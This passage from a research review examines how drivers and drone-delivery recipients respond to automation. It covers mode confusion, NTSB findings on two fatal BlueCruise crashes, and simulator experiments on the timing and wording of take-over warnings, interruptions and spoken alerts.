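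More training helps people understand a system, but may not improve their decisions or response times. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding* (2025), training improved drivers' knowledge of what driver-assistance systems can and cannot do. Its effects on their decisions were inconclusive, and drivers responded faster only in some comparisons.

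### Mode confusion

A driver can know exactly what a system can do and still be wrong about what it is doing now. Mode confusion is believing that a system is in a different mode from the one it is in. In a car, it is most dangerous when the system has stopped steering and the driver thinks it still is.

Carmakers try to prevent this by displaying the current mode. The Cadillac in Singer and Jenness's experiment had a light bar on top of the steering wheel:

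- **Green:** the system is steering.
- **Pulsing blue:** the driver is steering and overriding the system.
- **Flashing green:** the driver has looked away for too long.
- **Flashing red, with a beep or a vibrating seat:** the driver must take control now.
- **No light:** the system is off.

If the driver doesn't steer within about 10 seconds of the red light, a recorded voice tells the driver to take control. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car stops by itself, turns on its hazard lights and contacts the emergency services.

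The surprise handover tested this display on a real road. Singer and Jenness saw that some drivers did not realise the system had given control back, although all of them had just been trained on it and the light was directly in front of them. The two groups had answered almost all the questions about operating the system and reading its displays about equally well, so the AutonoDrive pitch apparently did not make the lights harder to understand. In a separate IIHS study, described in NOLN's *IIHS Report* (2019), drivers also did not always understand important information on the displays of such systems.

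It is harder to tell what a delivery drone is doing. When it hovers, it may be checking the ground, waiting for the customer's answer or about to lower the package, and all three can look the same from below. A customer who thinks the drone is still waiting might walk out to move the dog just as the package comes down. An app could show the mode in words, but only to someone looking at the phone.

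### What crash investigators found

Crash investigations show what can happen when people rely on partial automation outside experiments. In March 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings on two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. Both happened at night in early 2024, when Mustang Mach-E cars in hands-free mode hit stopped vehicles on a highway. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

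In San Antonio, the Ford hit a stationary Honda at about 75 miles per hour and killed the Honda's driver. According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the Ford driver repeatedly looked at the car's central screen and relied too heavily on the automation. In Philadelphia, the Ford was doing 72 in a 45-mile-per-hour work zone, and two people died. The investigators blamed alcohol, speeding and disengagement from driving, which was probably due to phone use and overreliance on the system.

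In both cases, a car ahead had swerved around the stopped vehicles moments earlier, so an attentive driver would have had at least some chance of avoiding them.

Ford's cars have a camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road, but a brief glance ahead reset the timer for the distraction alert, so a driver could look mostly at a screen without setting it off. The system also could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone in the same line of sight. Ford responded that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to KTVZ, a local television station.

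These investigations cannot isolate the effect of a system's name because they cover only drives that ended in a crash, and alcohol, speed, darkness and phones were involved too. They also don't establish what the drivers believed, since someone can know that the car needs watching and look at a screen anyway.

The investigators had raised overreliance before, in a 2017 report on a fatal crash with Tesla's Autopilot. One board member, Christopher Hart, added a comment that the name might lead drivers to think they need not pay attention, though this was not a finding that the name had caused the crash. BlueCruise is a much vaguer name, and very few people in the British survey thought it meant a car that needed no attention. Avoiding a boastful name evidently does not prevent overreliance.

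### Studies with drones

Three studies bring drones into the question, but none of them tests whether an announcement changes how closely a recipient watches.

*The Influence of Viability, Independence, and Self-Governance on Trust and Public Acceptance* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing the effect of telling people how autonomous a drone is, because it varied only the drone's description. Participants read short stories about a delivery drone. Some stories described it as autonomous, which meant that it had three qualities. These were, roughly, viability (the ability to cope with its surroundings), independence (the ability to work without human help) and self-governance (the ability to decide for itself how to proceed). In the other stories the drone lacked one of the three, and the researchers called it automated.

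The three qualities did not affect trust equally. This matters for how a company words its messages, because "autonomous" combines several claims. A customer who hears that a drone may need help could think that it sometimes asks a question, which might make them more attentive, or that it can't fly safely, which might just make them afraid.

The experiment also compared high-risk and low-risk deliveries. In the high-risk stories, the drone carried medical supplies over the city where the study took place. In the low-risk stories, it carried fast food over an imaginary city. Because the cargo and the place changed together, either could explain a difference between the high-risk and low-risk results. Participants never saw a drone, so the results cover trust but don't cover situation awareness.

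*Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (2025) varied what the drone actually did, rather than what people were told about it, over 19 real flights between hospitals and test sites in New York State. In 16 of them the pilot kept the drone in sight, and in the other three it flew out of sight with more autonomy. The researchers expected more autonomy to improve the pilots' situation awareness, but found little difference.

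This is very weak evidence that autonomy makes no difference. Only two pilots took part, both certified men in their early forties. Observers gave them the top awareness score on all three high-autonomy flights and only slightly lower scores on the others. The researchers calculated a statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) of 19% to 61% for the measures of pilot performance. Observers also based the awareness score on how well the pilots monitored altitude, which doesn't directly show what the pilots understood.

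In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Andersson and Othman (2026) tested 33 people, most of them young adults without military experience. Participants watched videos of an unmanned ground vehicle carrying supplies while a drone scouted about 10 seconds ahead. The study varied the ground vehicle's autonomy, not the drone's. On one mission, the vehicle made every decision itself. On the other, it stopped at possible obstacles and sent take-over requests, and participants chose whether to let it continue or take manual control.

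People felt more responsible when the vehicle asked them to decide, rating their responsibility 3.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.9 when it didn't ask. Their mental workload did not rise noticeably. Answering an occasional question may therefore not be much of a burden for someone with nothing else to do, but this may not apply to a customer who is on a phone call.

Participants also rated the system as less reliable when it asked for help (4.7 out of 7) than when it did not (5.1). A delivery company that asks its customers for help might see a similar loss of confidence.

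Andersson and Othman also looked at what people did when the drone's pictures didn't match the ground vehicle's view. In these cases the path was clear, but the drone's pictures showed a truck or fallen logs in the way. Participants took control 32% of the time, compared with 8% when the two views matched. They didn't need to in either case.

Several participants were unsure how old the drone's picture was, and one wanted the screen to show the time difference. A photo of the garden sent to a customer would likewise need a timestamp, because a dog in the picture may have moved since it was taken.

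The thesis can't show whether asking people to decide made them more aware. Participants rated their own awareness only once, after both missions, so there is no separate score for each level of autonomy.

### From the driver to the recipient

Drivers sit at the controls, are legally responsible and may die in a crash, so they have strong reasons to watch the road. If a sales pitch can still make them more relaxed, it might affect drone recipients even more, since recipients have none of these reasons to watch the drone.

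The car experiments mostly test whether an announcement makes attentive people careless, but people receiving a delivery may hardly be watching in the first place. If a customer is on the phone and wasn't planning to look outside, hearing that the drone is fully autonomous can't reduce their attention much, but hearing that it may need their help could raise it. A delivery company needs to know whether an announcement can make an inattentive person look up.

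A recipient may also assume that somebody else will deal with any problem, as some of the drivers may have done with a researcher beside them. This is reasonable for a delivery, because a remote pilot is responsible for the flight. An announcement might work better if it explained why the recipient's help is useful, such as, "Our pilot can't see your garden. We may ask you whether the landing spot is clear."

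How a drone should be described to recipients depends on what it needs from them. The name "Full Self-Driving" is misleading because the car needs the driver's attention throughout. If a drone can always find another spot or fly home, "fully autonomous" is a fair description from the recipient's point of view, whether or not recipients would like more control. Telling them that it may need help would make them watch it unnecessarily.

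Missing a take-over request is also usually less serious for a recipient than for a driver. The driver may kill someone, whereas the recipient will usually only miss the package, as long as the drone can abandon the delivery safely. For deliveries, a wrong response can therefore be worse than no response. Telling customers that the drone may need help could lead more of them to respond correctly, but it could also encourage some to step in when the drone didn't need help.

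## Experiments on the timing of warnings and other proactive messages

Most of the evidence on when a drone should warn its customer comes from driving simulators. The simulated car drives itself while the driver watches a video or plays a game, until the car reaches a situation it can't handle and the driver has to take over.

These experiments vary a sequence with four parts: a pre-alert, an explanation, the take-over request and the deadline, when the car reaches the obstacle. Few experiments include all four.

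### Five seconds or seven

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) tested how much difference two extra seconds of warning make. Thirty-two BMW employees sat in a simulator while the car drove itself along a motorway at 120 km/h (75 mph). The researchers gave them a search task on a screen and told them that the system was flawless and that they could ignore the road unless alerted. After about 14 minutes, the car in front swerved aside, revealing a crash in their lane, and a tone and an icon signalled them to take over. Half of them would reach the crash in 5 seconds and half in 7. They could brake, or check the next lane and move into it.

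Drivers given 5 seconds started to brake after 2.06 seconds on average, and drivers given 7 seconds after 3.10. The 7-second group used about half of its 2 extra seconds before braking, which left it almost a second more for the manoeuvre. Drivers given 5 seconds checked their mirrors and looked over their shoulders less, and three of them swerved onto the hard shoulder or stopped completely without needing to. The next lane was always empty, so moving over without looking never caused a crash.

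The evidence that the shorter warning led to worse driving comes from only 28 people, because the researchers excluded four who had paid more attention to the road. The 5-second group also braked and swerved harder than the 7-second group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups differed more clearly from 13 people who drove the same route manually. With 5 seconds of warning, the peak forces on the car were more than twice as high after automated driving as in manual driving. Even the 7-second group handled the car more roughly than manual drivers with 5 seconds, so two more seconds did not make up for having stopped watching the road.

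Later reviews support the finding about speed. *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021) cites a meta-analysis of 129 studies in which people took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were busy with a tablet or similar device. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* (Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues) describes a review which found that drivers under no time pressure typically take 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than drivers who have to hurry. People may respond slowly simply because they have time to spare.

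### A fast reaction without awareness

Two years after the BMW experiment, *Autonomous Driving* (Walch, Lange and colleagues) found no difference in response time between requests that came 4 and 6 seconds ahead. Thirty people watched videos that they knew they would be questioned about, while a simulated car drove towards a fog bank at 80 km/h. On average, they touched the steering wheel, which switched the automation off, about 1.75 seconds after the request. Only a third said they had tried to take in the scene before acting.

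This result is compatible with the earlier one because the two teams timed different things. Touching the wheel takes no knowledge of the road, so drivers can do it as soon as they notice the warning, and two more seconds make no difference. Gold and colleagues ignored small movements and timed the first deliberate braking or steering, which drivers have to decide on.

People under pressure can skip comprehension and projection, the second and third levels of situation awareness, which makes the response faster but often worse.

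*Literature Review of Handover Issues*, from the British driverless-car project Venturer, describes a 2009 study by Merat and Jamson, which found that drivers responded to the handover signal immediately but braked less effectively than manual drivers because they were less aware of the situation. In a 2014 simulator study by Merat and colleagues, drivers travelling at 70 mph needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering.

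A customer who taps "Land here" one second after the phone buzzes may not have looked at the lawn.

To protect drivers who act before they look, Walch and colleagues suggest that the car could monitor their inputs for a while after the handover and correct dangerous ones. A drone could more simply leave out any option it can't carry out. That would have kept many people in the experiment by Gundappa and colleagues from choosing impossible landings.

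### Warnings before the request

A pre-alert gives people time to stop what they are doing. In *Priming Drivers before Handover in Semi-Autonomous Cars*, van der Heiden, Iqbal and Janssen (2017) tested two kinds of pre-alert with 24 drivers. In half of the drives, people also did a task on a phone, either transcribing a lecture video or entering events in a calendar. One second before every handover, a recorded voice announced that the automation was off. In the pre-alert drives, beeps started 20 seconds before that, either in three bursts or in a continuous series that sped up like a parking sensor. After taking over, drivers might have to brake for a dog or steer past construction cones.

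With a pre-alert, drivers looked at the road more before the handover, stopped the phone task earlier and reacted faster to the hazard. The researchers found the accelerating beeps especially promising because the beeps conveyed urgency. But the comparison was biased towards the pre-alerts, since one second is far too little time to take over a car. The experiment shows that 20 seconds of warning is better than one, but not whether 20 is better than eight.

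*Preparing Drivers for Planned Control Transitions in Automated Cars* (Holländer and Pfleging, 2018) compared a countdown in seconds, a shrinking bar and no advance warning before drivers had to take over. Each of the 24 participants experienced all three, on automated drives of about 90 seconds that ended near a motorway exit. During the drives they wrote messages, corrected an email or watched a video. When the request came, they had ten seconds to take over on an empty road.

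Participants took 2.8 seconds on average to respond, and neither the shrinking bar nor the countdown had a significant effect on response times or driving quality. Holländer and Pfleging conclude that a chance to prepare improves driving, but their statistical tests do not support this. Eighteen participants preferred the bar and five the countdown. Four said they could follow the bar out of the corner of their eye, and another four had ignored the countdown because they weren't looking at it. A shrinking bar at the edge of a laptop screen could similarly show a customer that the drone is getting close, without giving them anything to read.

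An early warning seems to help most when the take-over request alone leaves too little time, as expected from the time budget. *Beyond mere take-over requests* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) cites one experiment in which almost all drivers crashed when they had only 2 seconds, and another in which situation awareness kept improving as the available time increased to 20 seconds. So people may be able to act after a few seconds but still have only a rough picture of the scene. None of these experiments tested a warning given several minutes ahead, so they don't show when people start to forget one.

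### Explaining before or after the event

Wiehr and colleagues tested whether drivers also want to know why they have to take over. Twenty-three people aged 21 to 29 played a number puzzle on a tablet while a simulated car approached a construction zone. Each time, another vehicle, such as a truck with an unsecured load, added to the danger. The take-over request was always a beep 15 seconds before the zone, and on some drives a spoken message came 15 seconds before the beep.

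| Version | 30 seconds ahead | 15 seconds ahead | Average rank (1 = best) | Time pressure (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beep only | Nothing | Beep | 3.61 | 6.57 |
| Explanation with the request | Nothing | Beep, then explanation | 2.83 | 5.53 |
| Advance notice | Notice that a request will come | Beep | 1.87 | 2.48 |
| Advance notice with explanation | Notice and explanation | Beep | 1.70 | 5.35 |

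People liked advance notice, but they did not significantly prefer notice with an explanation to notice without one. They also did not significantly prefer an explanation at the moment of the request to a beep alone. One person said the explanation was so distracting that they forgot to take over.

The explanations were long. One took three sentences to describe a swerving red car, including the possibility that its driver was ill or drunk. Eight people said that advance notice with an explanation took too long or gave too much information. The average rating of time pressure was also about twice as high with an explanation as with advance notice alone, even though the deadline was the same. Shorter explanations might have worked better.

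These results show only what people preferred, since Wiehr and colleagues did not report how well the participants took over. Because the pandemic closed the university, 23 of the planned 48 people took part.

In one version of the warning that Walch and colleagues tested, a message about fog appeared for two seconds before the take-over request. More than half of the participants preferred this version, but participants took longer to touch the wheel with it. The researchers timed responses from the first message, so some of the delay may have come from people waiting for the request. Participants also learned little from the explanation, since they could already see the fog. A customer watching a hovering drone can't see why it is waiting, so the same kind of message would be more useful.

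Walch and colleagues cite advice from Koo and colleagues (2014) that a car should give both the reason and what it is about to do in a critical situation, while the reason is enough in an uncritical one. For a delivery, the critical message might be "Something is on the landing spot. The drone will fly home in 30 seconds."

An explanation can also come after the event. Gundappa and colleagues report from earlier driving research that such explanations can increase people's trust and understanding and improve their later driving. A customer who has to answer a question needs the reason before answering. But if the drone has solved the problem itself, the company can wait until the package is on the ground and then write, "We used the driveway because something was lying on the grass." This doesn't distract the customer during the delivery, and it may prompt them to clear the lawn next time.

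### Silent, notifying, suggesting or acting

A system that sends messages unprompted also has to settle how much to do by itself. Kraus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Trust in Proactive Conversational Assistants*, distinguish four degrees of proactivity. For a drone that finds something on the grass, they might look like this:

- **None:** the app gives advice only if the customer asks for it.
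- **Notification:** the phone shows that the drone has a suggestion, which the customer can open or ignore.
- **Suggestion:** the app proposes using the driveway and asks the customer to agree.
- **Intervention:** the drone uses the driveway and tells the customer.

In one experiment, 42 people, most of them students, planned two do-it-yourself projects with advice from a small humanoid robot. At each step they chose one of four tools or methods. Each person experienced only one degree of proactivity. People rated the robot as more competent and reliable when it notified them than when it chose for them, although it always chose the best option available. Overall trust in the robot did not differ significantly.

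Task difficulty also mattered. People rated the notifying robot as more competent than the silent one in the easier project, building a nesting box, but the silent robot did about as well in the harder project. The researchers attribute this to the effort of asking for help, which people find worthwhile only when they need the help.

The researchers also tried to time the robot's messages to moments when people were unsure. One version of the robot spoke at fixed steps, 8 seconds after the screen appeared, and the other spoke when someone had chosen nothing for 12 seconds. A check found no sign that the second version had responded to people's uncertainty, and the researchers concluded that a delay is a poor trigger because it can have many causes. A customer who doesn't answer a drone's question may be thinking about it, talking to someone else or unaware that the phone has buzzed.

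The right degree of proactivity may depend on the situation. In *Including Social Expectations for Trustworthy Proactive Human-Robot Dialogue* (Kraus, Wagner and colleagues, 2022), 163 people watched interactive online videos of a household robot and chose how to respond to it. In one version the robot adapted: it offered to put away the shopping, kept quiet about a half-read newspaper and threw away an empty bottle without asking. In each of the other four versions, its degree of proactivity stayed the same.

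People's trust in the adaptive robot rose from the first rating to the second, but so did their trust in the robot that always acted by itself. The order of the scenes may explain the rise for the robot that always acted by itself, because people gave the first rating just after the newspaper scene, where tidying up was unwelcome, and the second just after the bottle scene, where it was welcome. The researchers conclude that adapting to people's expectations increases trust, but no two versions of the robot differed significantly in trust after correction for multiple comparisons.

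In the newspaper scene, the character had left the table to answer the phone and still wanted to finish reading, yet 65% of participants asked the silent robot for help and 41% asked the notifying one. When the robot offered to tidy up or started doing so, people tended to decline or stop it. People may accept help more readily when it is their own idea.

This is a reason to notify delivery customers and let them decide, but they can easily miss a notification during a phone call. A company could combine notifying with acting by announcing that the drone will use the driveway in 20 seconds unless the customer objects. This works only if the drone can use the driveway safely when the customer doesn't answer.

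### The cost of warning early

A machine can warn early only if it detects early that it may need help. Wiehr and colleagues acknowledge that a car can't realistically predict 30 seconds ahead that someone nearby will run a red light. A machine that warns on weaker evidence will raise more false alarms, and even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when real trouble is rare.

Lu and colleagues based the warning on the car's location, so it did not depend on early detection. Forty-one people used a tablet while a simulated car drove them through towns and countryside. Twelve seconds before a zebra crossing, they received a request to monitor the road. If pedestrians were crossing, a take-over request followed 7 seconds later, which left 5 seconds before a collision. If nobody was crossing, the car kept driving itself. On a comparison drive, people received only the take-over request,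 again 5 seconds before a collision.

With the monitoring request, drivers looked up at the road, responded faster to the take-over request and kept a larger safety margin. They also reported a lower workload and more trust in the system.

A delivery company could likewise send its pre-alert on every flight, before the drone has detected anything.

In each participant's last drive, the car prompted them to monitor the road but sent no take-over request when they needed to act. By then, people had learned to expect a request. They responded later than when they had received one, and some did not respond at all. A customer at the window might likewise see the dog get up but wait for a prompt about it on the phone. If the app has a stop button, the pre-alert should therefore say that the customer can use it at any time.

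Lu and colleagues also describe studies by Naujoks and colleagues (2016) and Tijerina and colleagues (2017) in which drivers relied less on warnings after false alarms. A pre-alert on every flight would nearly always be unnecessary. But "Your drone arrives in one minute" is true and useful even when nothing goes wrong, so a company could add the request for help to that message.

Early detection also matters less for a drone, which can hover to postpone the deadline, than for a car travelling at 120 km/h.

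### From the simulator to a two-minute delivery

Several of these results came from short periods of automated driving. The automated part lasted about 90 seconds in Holländer and Pfleging's experiment, two to four minutes in Walch and colleagues' and less than three minutes in van der Heiden and colleagues'. A drone spends a similar time near a house. After only a few minutes of doing something else, people benefited from a pre-alert and grabbed the wheel without looking, so both effects could well occur during a delivery.

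The difference between automated and manual driving in Gold and colleagues' experiment is less certain to apply to drone delivery, because it was measured after about 14 minutes of automation. The 35 to 40 seconds that drivers took to regain steady steering matter only if a customer has to steer the drone.

The exact timings don't apply to deliveries either, since a customer may first have to find a phone and walk to a window. The drivers had also practised. Van der Heiden and colleagues gave each person twelve handovers in a single session, and Walch and colleagues gave nine in a single session, whereas a customer may go years without being asked to take over. Gold and colleagues gave each person only one handover, which is closer to a real delivery, but they had already introduced the warning during a practice drive.

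The experiments are also five to thirteen years old, and few of the participants had used similar systems before. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, only six of the 41 participants had experience with partially automated driving. People who now use such systems every day may respond faster because the request is familiar, or more slowly because they have come to trust the car.

Eriksson and colleagues point out that average response times don't show how long the slowest people take. In Holländer and Pfleging's experiment, the slowest response took almost 9 seconds, about three times the average.

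One remedy is to adapt warnings to each person. Sonntag, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, argue that fixed warnings don't account for differences in drivers' states. They propose a system that adapts to the individual driver, and studied it in rural and urban driving scenarios. More simply, a delivery app could send its pre-alert earlier when the customer's phone is locked than when the customer is already looking at it.

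## Experiments on interruption and the mental load of messages

Even a well-timed warning interrupts what a person is doing. The driving experiments mostly measured how people responded to the warning, because avoiding a crash matters more than the interrupted activity, such as watching a video. During a delivery, the activity that a message interrupts, such as a phone call, may matter more to the user than the package does.

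### What an interruption costs

An interruption adds time both before and after the interrupting task. People need a moment to turn away from what they are doing, which researchers call interruption lag. Afterwards they need time to work out where they had got to, which is called resumption lag. If the customer takes 3 seconds to look up from the laptop, 10 to answer a question about the dog and 15 to find the right line in the document again, the interruption takes 28 seconds in total.

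Laboratory researchers mostly measure resumption lag, the time people take to return to a task after an interruption. They also count errors in the interrupted task and ask people how frustrated they were. In many of these experiments, the researcher chooses when to interrupt and the participant has to switch tasks at once. This makes the effects of interruptions easy to compare, but a customer on a call can ignore a message for a while.

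How much a message disrupts someone depends on when it arrives. Most work falls into units, and researchers call the boundary between two units a breakpoint. Someone writing an email reaches a small breakpoint at the end of a sentence, a medium one at the end of a paragraph and a large one on pressing "Send". Interrupting people in the middle of demanding work makes them slower to resume it and more annoyed.

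In *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling*, Iqbal and Bailey (2007) tested software that holds a message until the user reaches a breakpoint. In their first study, statistical models detected breakpoints reasonably well but were worse than expected at distinguishing the three sizes of breakpoint. In the second, people were less frustrated and reacted faster when messages arrived at breakpoints than when they arrived immediately.

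Holding a message until a breakpoint can delay the answer even when it makes the customer react faster. If the next breakpoint is 30 seconds away and waiting for it makes the customer 3 seconds quicker to react, the answer arrives 27 seconds later than if the message had been sent immediately. A take-over request usually can't wait for a breakpoint, but a pre-alert can, because it can go out at any time in the last few minutes before the drone arrives.

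Breakpoints also occur during phone use. *Towards Attention-aware Adaptive Notification on Smart Phones*, by Okoshi, Nozaki and colleagues, proposes Attelia, a system that detects these breakpoints and delivers notifications then to reduce mental load. It would be of limited help in the kitchen, because software on the phone can detect the call but not that the customer is also reading something on a laptop.

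### How much effort a sentence takes

Some messages are harder to take in than others, even when they arrive at a good moment. Researchers can measure this with a dual-task experiment, in which people listen to sentences while doing something else, such as keeping a simulated car in its lane or following a moving dot with a mouse. If people steer worse during one kind of sentence than another, that kind probably takes up mental capacity they need for steering.

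Long sentences take more effort to understand because listeners have to hold the beginning in memory until they reach the end. So do sentences with one clause inside another. In "The dog that the drone detected is asleep", the listener has to keep the dog in mind while a second subject and verb go by. "The drone detected a dog. It is asleep" avoids this. Predictable words take less effort than surprising ones, which is a problem for take-over requests because hardly anyone expects a question about a lawn during a phone call. Using the same wording every time would help regular customers, but not first-time customers, who would not recognise it.

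Researchers measure mental effort in three main ways. Errors show the effect on performance, but only if researchers record them in both tasks. Pupils widen with effort quickly enough to show which part of a sentence was difficult. But they respond far more strongly to light, so pupil size would be a useless measure for someone who turns from a laptop to a sunny window. Ratings such as the NASA-TLX work anywhere, but they can miss a sentence that was hard for only two seconds.

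### A tone, a sentence or a silent screen

A message shown only on a screen works only if the person looks at it. In *The Effect of Urgency of Take-Over Requests During Highly Automated Driving* (Naujoks, Mai and Neukum), 16 people did another task while a simulated car drove itself through congested traffic. They had to take over when the lane markings ended on a straight road, changed at roadworks or disappeared on a sharp bend. They put their hands back on the wheel sooner and kept the car in its lane better when the request came with a sound than when it was only visual. The difference was largest in the difficult situations, such as the bend.

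In *Driver compliance to take-over requests with different auditory outputs in conditional automation*, Forster, Naujoks and colleagues tested whether speech adds anything to a tone. Seventeen people read a magazine while a simulated car drove itself at 130 km/h. Twenty seconds before the lane markings became ambiguous, the car beeped twice and a display on the windscreen turned orange. Each person took two drives, and on one of them a recorded voice also said in German, "Unclear lane ahead, please take over soon". The spoken message lasted 3.5 seconds and gave no information that wasn't on the display.

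| Average time after the warning began | Tone | Tone and speech |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 1.3 s | 1.4 s |
| A hand on the wheel | 7.8 s | 5.7 s |
| Magazine down, both hands free | 9.1 s | 6.1 s |
| Automation switched off | 9.9 s | 8.3 s |

Only the differences in the middle two rows were statistically significant. So the tone was enough to make people look up, and the speech helped them realise they had to put the magazine down. One driver who heard only the tone switched the automation off while still holding the magazine.

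This result depended on the order of the drives. Speech had an advantage only among people who had the tone on their first drive and speech on their second. People who had speech first responded about as fast with the tone alone afterwards, apparently because they had learned what the display meant. But they had had no practice when they heard the speech, so speech may have helped them about as much as one practice run. This matters for drone delivery because most customers who receive a take-over request will be newcomers.

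Unlike typical newcomers, these drivers all came from the research institute's panel of test drivers and had completed extensive simulator training, but the researchers told them nothing about the warnings beforehand. Sixteen of the 17 preferred the version with speech, and the other said the speech could become annoying if it came too often.

### What the message should contain

Koo and colleagues compared three spoken messages in a simulated car that could brake by itself. Just before the car braked, a voice told drivers what it was doing, why (there was an obstacle ahead), or both. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason drove better, and drivers preferred this message. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings.

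For a customer who can already see the drone, this favours "Something is on the grass" over "The drone is hovering".

Adding detail to a message helps only up to a point. In *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021) showed 225 online participants a one-minute video of a ride in an automated car. Eleven seconds before the end, eight of the nine groups received a request to take over because of roadworks. The requests had four levels of detail, and half of these eight groups also heard a voice. Afterwards the researchers asked how many people were on the construction site, what the speed limit was, whether the car had overtaken a truck and what colour the car in front was. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of four.

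| Content of the request | Display and tone | Display, tone and speech |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the driver must take over | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| The reason: roadworks | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Distances, nearby vehicles and the speed limit | 1.72 | 1.40 |
| The same, with objects such as road signs highlighted | 1.72 | 1.84 |
| No request at all | 1.72 | |

Less detailed requests went with lower awareness scores, and Colley and colleagues conclude that highly abstract information worsens awareness. But the detailed requests had an advantage, because they included the speed limit and one question asked for it. Among people who saw only a display, 2 of the 25 who received the reason knew the speed limit, compared with 16 of the 25 whose display included it. This question accounts for the entire gap of 0.56 between those two groups' scores, so they may have understood the rest of the scene equally well.

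Speech didn't raise the scores either. Averaged over the four levels of detail, they were 1.44 without speech and 1.39 with it. This is consistent with the two simulator experiments, because speech had little to add in the online study. Every request there came with a warning sound, and the researchers had told people to follow the whole ride attentively, so nobody was distracted by reading a magazine.

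The people who received no request answered as many questions correctly as most of the others, but felt much less well informed. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the adequacy of the warning 2.4, while the other groups rated it between 3.6 and 4.3. Customers could likewise tell a delivery company that its messages were helpful even if the messages had not helped them notice a hazard such as a dog.

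A message can also make people look at the scene instead of describing it for them. Colley and colleagues describe work by Clark and colleagues in which drivers answered questions before taking over, such as what colour the vehicle in front was. Answering such questions can raise drivers' awareness. Colley and colleagues suggest that a car could hand over control only after the driver picks the correct answer from a randomly ordered list. A delivery app could ask "What is on the grass?" and offer "A dog", "A hose", "Nothing" and "I can't see it". Answering would take slightly longer than pressing a "Yes, it's clear" button, but would be harder to do without looking.

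In 2019, Köhn and colleagues tested a more intrusive method, interrupting drivers every 30 seconds to show them the road ahead on the screen they were using. The drivers reacted faster and rated their own awareness higher, but their mental load rose. In a two-minute delivery, this method would interrupt the user about four times, nearly always unnecessarily.

### What drone pilots ask for

A remote pilot may supervise many vehicles at once, unlike a car driver. In *Seeing, Hearing, Feeling*, Knieriemen, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), from Saarland University and the German AI research centre DFKI, worked on alerts for such pilots. They first asked 55 people with drone experience, 48 of whom had a formal permit, to describe problems that had happened or could happen to them during a flight. The pilots described 154 situations, of which 56 involved a collision or the risk of one, 36 involved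 pilot error and 24 involved signal loss.

The researchers then invited eight pilots to design alerts for four of these problems: a tree in the way, a bird of prey, a strong crosswind and a failing battery. The pilots sat in front of a paper picture of a control-room screen that showed views from nine drones and a map. They could draw, play sounds, type sentences for a computer voice and try vibrations on a smartwatch.

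All 32 resulting designs used both sight and sound, and 22 included vibration. Most of the pilots started with a quick signal, such as a beep, a colour or a frame around the affected drone, and then gave the details in text or speech. All eight pilots wanted stronger signals for more urgent problems. One suggested adding vibration after about ten seconds, particularly if the operator had missed the sound and the text.

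These are the preferences of trained pilots, and nobody tested whether the alerts work. The pilots had no deadline and no other task that an extra signal could interrupt, which may be why some of their spoken warnings were long. One typed, "Battery warning! Power drop leads to insufficient capacity to reach the destination". At 150 words a minute, that takes about 5 seconds to say, while "Battery low, can't reach destination" would take 2.

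Customers can do nothing about a failing battery or a lost signal, so those alerts should go only to the remote pilot. But vibration would suit customers too, because they can feel it during a phone call without the other person hearing it.

Knieriemen and colleagues also cite aviation research in which pilots preferred alarms they could cancel, because continuous alarms disrupted communication and problem-solving. A customer on a call also needs to be able to silence an alert, but the app shouldn't treat silencing it as a response to the drone's prompt.

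### When people obey a voice

Speech can influence what people decide as well as how quickly they act. In *Can we talk?* (Bogg, Birrell and colleagues, 2021), 24 staff and students at Coventry University in England played a game that looked like a simplified air traffic radar. None had worked in air traffic control. Coloured squares drifted towards the centre of the screen, and players had to clear them before they collided or reached the centre. A software assistant either sent no messages, wrote them in a text window or spoke them. Each of four groups of six played with a different level of automation.

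People cleared 13.7 squares a minute with the voice and 13.3 without messages, a gain of about 4%. The statistical tests counted each minute of play as a separate observation, although only 24 people took part, so the gain is less certain than it looks. Workload ratings didn't differ. The researchers also paused the game to test awareness, but people left 70% of the questions blank and got most of the rest wrong, so those results are of no use.

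Hearing messages instead of reading them had a larger effect on whether people followed advice. In one group, the assistant sometimes recommended going for valuable squares instead of those that posed the greatest danger. People followed this riskier advice 53% of the time when they read it and 75% of the time when they heard it. That group had only six people, but the result is a reason for caution. If a calm voice says "The spot looks clear. Shall I lower the package?", a customer may agree without looking, which would make the question useless to the company.

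Bogg's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Improving Human Autonomy Teaming Efficacy Through a Voice Communication Interface*, tested spoken messages in a drone-monitoring task. Thirty-six volunteers, 12 with experience of the aviation industry, used their own computers at home to watch simulated drones over the English Midlands and stop any that were about to enter restricted airspace, for example above a prison. For each of these drones, the software recommended contacting it, sending another drone to intercept it or marking the area as off limits. Each volunteer tried the software with no voice, with short spoken messages and with longer ones that included the reason for the recommendation.

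When the software worked properly, all its recommendations were correct. People followed 75% of them without speech and 85% with speech, whether or not it included reasons, but their total scores hardly differed. They also looked up details about the drones less often with speech, and least often when it gave reasons. Bogg interprets this as a sign that people needed less effort to stay aware. It could also mean that they checked less, and tests of their awareness showed no difference between the three versions.

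People cut off 65% of the short spoken warnings, which lasted 6 to 7 seconds, and 87% of the warnings with reasons, which lasted 10 to 12 seconds. On average, they heard 4.1 seconds of the short warnings and 5.0 seconds of the long ones, so several extra seconds of explanation added less than one second of listening. The recommendation came at the end, so people who interrupted the voice had presumably read it on the screen.

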